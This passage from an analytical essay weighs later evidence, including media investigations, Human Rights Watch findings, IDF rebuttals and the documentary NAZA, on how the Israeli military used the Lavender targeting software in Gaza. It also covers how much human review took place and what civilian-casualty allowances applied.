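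Elliott's main evidence is the speed of the strikes. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. He finds it implausible that so few lawyers could review that many targets. By his own numbers, though, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but much longer than 20 seconds. Cox objected that many strikes do not need a lawyer's review, and Elliott accepts that the military had probably validated some of the targets before the war. Those 100 hours also came before the date the officers gave for the approval of Lavender's lists, so the figures are evidence that the military was working very quickly, but not of how it used Lavender.

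Elliott's reconciliation is persuasive on the human check, because a directive can exist even when many people don't follow it. He is less convincing when he says that the two sides agree on what the tools do. He describes Lavender as software that sorts people by attributes its users have chosen, and assumes that both sides accept this description. But the IDF denies both designing and using AI to identify militants, and haste in October 2023 cannot explain that disagreement.

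## What has later evidence shown about the denial?

Later evidence is most relevant to whether the military has software that predicts who is a militant, and some of it comes from the military's own people.

### Predicting who is a militant

In February 2023, eight months before the war, the commander of Unit 8200's Data Science and AI centre spoke at Tel Aviv University's AI week, appearing as "Col. Yoav". He described a system that learns from lists of known militants and then finds other "dangerous people" who resemble them. His team ranked the results and set a threshold, but he insisted that people make the decisions. Israeli media covered the talk, and Abraham later obtained footage of it for the Lavender article. The Guardian revisited the video on 11 April 2024, eight days after the denial.

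The talk is independent of the six officers' accounts. It predates the war, and the speaker was a serving commander with no wish to discredit his own unit, though he may have wanted its work to sound impressive. He did not call the system Lavender, so Human Rights Watch concludes only that it was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The name matters little for testing the denial, because the IDF denied using *any* AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. A system that ranks people by their likeness to known militants does try to predict that.

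The IDF's denial is in the present tense, so it could still be true if the military had stopped using the colonel's system by April 2024. But the IDF's replies to the Lavender story do not mention a retired system. The colonel's insistence that people make the decisions supports the rest of the IDF's account. So does a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, who wrote that a "target machine" could produce tens of thousands of targets while people kept the decision to attack. But Sariel also complained that people were a bottleneck in approving targets as well as in finding them.

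Human Rights Watch drew on the talk and the book for its September 2024 account of how Lavender assigns suspicion. It had no access to the software, so the account is an informed inference. Its main objection is that the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, whereas a model of this kind gives everyone some degree of suspicion, and may raise it for habits that are neither illegal nor threatening. The IDF had not mentioned the tool Where's Daddy? in its replies. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses software that does what the officers said this tool does, but could not confirm any other technical details.

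On 29 December 2024, The Washington Post published *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war*, which contained more testimony about Lavender itself. According to a summary in the Israeli daily The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender, which the military developed in 2020, scores each person on how likely he is to be a member of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Most of the scoring factors they listed are also in Sariel's book, so they may have been repeating what was already public. One factor they listed, being named in Hamas files, is not among the examples Abraham took from the book.

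The three were anonymous, and some of them could be among Abraham's six, but another newsroom had obtained the same description of a score. The date of 2020 is also consistent with Human Rights Watch's statement that the military first used the colonel's system in Gaza in 2021. It fits the officers' memory of an auxiliary tool that gained a larger role after 7 October better than it fits Abraham's remark that the military developed Lavender to create human targets "in the current war".

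The Post's sources also said that estimates from various algorithms fed into the Gospel, which analysts could query. An analyst who typed in a name and read the result might reasonably think of the whole system as a database. This would help explain how the IDF's word "database" and the officers' description could refer to the same software.

The nearest thing to an official concession came in September 2026, when unnamed security officials told Ben Kimon (2026), in the Hebrew article *The technology at the centre of the NAZA storm*, that the military uses various algorithms for "incrimination" and that at least two people are involved before any strike. In April 2024 the IDF Spokesperson had denied to +972 that the military used AI to incriminate targets. "Algorithm" is broader than "AI", and the officials did not mention Lavender. But they were answering criticism of the use of AI to incriminate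 targets, and they defended the practice by pointing to the people involved. They did not deny that the software played a part.

### Whether people checked the results

The Washington Post also reported an argument within the IDF's senior ranks. According to The Jerusalem Post, the argument was about the quality of the intelligence that AI produced, whether AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny, and whether the focus on technology had weakened the military's other intelligence skills. This is evidence that people inside the military shared some of the officers' worries, but it does not show how often anyone approved a wrongly marked man as a target.

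The Post's report describes an internal audit of software that searched intercepted calls. Hamas members often used *batikh*, Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the auditors found that the software could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit. The audit did not test Lavender's ratings, but it shows one way errors could enter them, because an innocent call flagged by one program could become a reason for suspicion in another. It is unknown whether the military passed such results to Lavender.

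The IDF told the Post that it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangered lives. It said that better ways of compiling information make the process more accurate and that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. An Israeli intelligence official, quoted by the technology site Slashdot, added that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the "big data processing" systems. A recommendation must first pass an analyst's vetting, and a senior officer then places it in the target bank, the military's store of targets for future strikes.

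That again describes the required steps, which some units skipped, according to the officers who spoke to The New York Times. Two people could satisfy the rule by signing without looking at the underlying intelligence, just as the 20 seconds B. said he spent on each target counted as a human check.

The IDF made a different argument about the witnesses in the autumn of 2026, after the release of *NAZA*, a documentary about the bombing whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham directed it with Rachel Szor, and the Guardian co-produced it. In Abraham and Szor (2026), *‘NAZA’*, the directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations. If all six Lavender officers are in the film, 18 of its witnesses are new, but outsiders cannot check this because the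 directors conceal every witness's identity.

The IDF Spokesperson's Unit replied that intelligence staff usually know only the "limited, initial stages" of targeting, and that operational bodies plan and approve the strikes. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports this reply and a seven-point rebuttal of 1 October. The reply is a fair objection to an intelligence officer's claims about what a commander weighed before a strike. It is much weaker against claims about Lavender, because deciding whether a man is a militant belongs to those initial stages. The film's directors also say on its Hebrew website that their witnesses include people who worked in directing fire as well as in intelligence.

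In the rebuttal, the IDF repeated its description of Lavender as a database for analysts and said that AI has "never independently selected targets to strike". This again does not rule out a system that produces a score for an analyst to read before selecting a target. The IDF had some reason to complain about the film, since the directors did not show it to the military before the premiere, which left the military unable to answer specific allegations in advance.

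### How many deaths the rules allowed

Most evidence about the casualty allowance concerns the wider strike policy, which would be the same whether Lavender or a person had identified the target. *The New York Times* published the most important investigation, "Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians", on 26 December 2024. It concerned an order that the military issued at the start of the war. In its January 2025 response, the IDF conceded only that it had adjusted which ranks could approve a given level of expected civilian harm.

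Later Israeli reporting has strengthened the evidence that the military used numbers when weighing civilian deaths. A senior military source told Ben Kimon in September 2026 that there are tiers of expected civilian deaths, each requiring senior approval. The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* cited the newspaper's earlier reporting on a formula for how many civilian deaths are acceptable per Hamas official. The newspaper said the military never meant the formula to produce automatic approval. Both reports are sympathetic to the IDF, and neither relies on the six officers.

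The remaining dispute is over how the military used numerical limits on civilian casualties. In its October rebuttal the IDF said that its directives had never given "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander, figures it attributed to a person in the film. As in Lerner's post of April 2024, the word "automatic" means that the denial does not cover strikes that an officer approved individually, however briefly he considered them. RUSI notes that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan also had a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", so a number alone does not show that the Israeli military abandoned proportionality. The commentary nevertheless found the claim of fixed limits more likely, because the number of strikes left legal advisers little time to examine each one.

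The largest number of civilian deaths the military would permit in a strike remains unsettled. One man in *NAZA* says the military approved a strike in which it expected up to 500 civilian deaths. The IDF called this "completely false" and said it had never approved anything near that number, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). The officers' highest figure in April 2024 was about 300, for the strike on Ayman Nofal, so the new claim does not confirm theirs. Ben Kimon's military source went further than the official denial and said the tiers reach only a few dozen deaths. If the source was right, the officers were wrong about both Nofal and Wisam Farhat.

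In May 2024 Human Rights Watch also found some documentary evidence of how the military estimated the number of people at risk. The evidence was data in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website, where the military had apparently published it by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave each block's population, which matched a ten-year-old census, how many people had moved, and a running count of attacks. This resembles the officers' account of how software estimated the number of people in a house. Even if half the people in a block have left, three families may have moved into one of its houses, and an average for the block would not show this.

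Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or what the military used it for, and the figures covered blocks rather than single houses. Other accounts suggest the military had better information. Two of the Post's sources described software that combined drone footage with phone signals, and the man in *NAZA* who spoke of 500 deaths remembered a map with detailed information on the residents of particular flats. RUSI saw no reason to doubt the accuracy of the estimates, given how closely Israel watches Gaza. However, an officer could not tell from detailed records of who lived in a flat before the war who was sheltering there in November.

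The IDF said in October 2026 that its assessments after strikes had led to reviews of "hundreds of incidents". By this account, the military did examine the results of some strikes. A few hundred reviews would still be compatible with the officers' complaint that staff skipped the usual assessment after strikes on junior suspects, since the military had already attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023.

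Another set of Israeli records became public in August 2025, when Local Call reported on a military intelligence database of named militants. The article's headline, which the film's website reproduces, was that 83 percent of those killed in Gaza were civilians, or about five for every militant. The figure covers deaths in the war as a whole, including in ground fighting, and does not show how a man became a target. The database might well share records with Lavender, since both belong to the same intelligence directorate, but the published figure does not establish a link. It also cannot be used to test the casualty allowance, because the allowance was a limit rather than an average.

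### Analyses from 2025 and 2026

Several later works repeat the claims about Lavender more confidently, although the evidence has not strengthened as much. Noah Sylvia, who wrote the RUSI commentary, repeats in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025) that outsiders cannot say exactly what the IDF's systems do without access to them. He nevertheless considers it "clear" that the military used AI to speed up and expand its targeting rather than refine it. He bases this on the media reports and the number of targets struck. The number of targets is sound evidence of speed, but it does not show what Lavender contributed, because an army can also strike quickly by approving old files or easing its rules.

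Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar at Leiden University, carefully keeps her conclusions conditional in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. She argues that if staff acted on Lavender's recommendations after checking only that the target was a man, even occasionally, they broke the rule of distinction. She reports the numbers less carefully, turning the officers' peak of up to 37,000 people into "at least 37,000" recommendations in the first six weeks.

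Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, go further. They argued in a June 2026 paper that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law, and discussed the paper that September in the netzpolitik.org interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Their legal argument starts from Lavender's design. Once everybody has a score, whoever sets the threshold also decides how many people become targets, and therefore how many civilians the military will mark by mistake. This is a good reason to ask who chose the threshold and on what evidence. Rehak cites +972's reporting for what the military actually did. Woodcock also says that the Israeli military describes Lavender as an advanced system for tracking down and targeting militants, which is the description the IDF disputes.

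These accounts differ on how the software learned. Andersin writes that the military trained Lavender by supervised learning, which needs labelled examples of each category. Rehak, like Human Rights Watch, describes positive-unlabelled learning, which needs labelled examples of only one. None of these writers has seen the system. Their works are useful for understanding the legal consequences if the officers are right, but they rely on the same six officers and so do not further confirm what the officers said.

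The newest article in +972, Ben Daniel (2026), *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, appeared on 30 November. It opens with an exchange from the second day of the war, which the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth first published. Herzi Halevi, then head of the military, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu replied, and told him to bring down buildings.

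If the account is accurate, it is good evidence of pressure from the top, and it comes from outside the circle of intelligence officers. Ben Daniel argues that AI then supplied the missing targets and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate lawful decisions. But the exchange does not mention Lavender, and the 15,000 targets that Israel had struck by 10 November include buildings that the Gospel or an analyst could have suggested. The exchange also shows a prime minister willing to bomb without targets, which makes it less certain that the bombing depended on software.

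Abraham's 2024 article blamed thousands of deaths on the program's "decisions", but he and Szor now place more of the responsibility on people. They call the killing of civilians premeditated and intentional. The IDF rejects this. The directors' view implies that Lavender's error rate matters less than the orders its users received.

The tools also have defenders outside the military. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom the IDF briefed on its AI in 2021, told The Washington Post that finding an enemy's capabilities faster shortens a war and reduces casualties. In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion article for Israel National News, Neustein (2026) argues that Israel had no time for manual work because Hamas held some 240 hostages, Israel faced threats on several other fronts, and its allies wanted a quick end to the campaign. Without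 Lavender, she writes, the army would have had to flatten whole areas with artillery. She adds that human analysts have prejudices of their own, an argument close to B.'s.

The comparison with flattening whole areas leaves out the officers' statement that in earlier wars the military did not bomb junior militants at home at all. Neustein's defence is also awkward for the IDF, because the software she defends is much closer to the one in the officers' accounts than to a database for looking things up. She offers no inside knowledge, but she describes Lavender as a "combatant-targeting" system that turns masses of intelligence into "actionable targets", and praises it for doing so faster than any analyst could.
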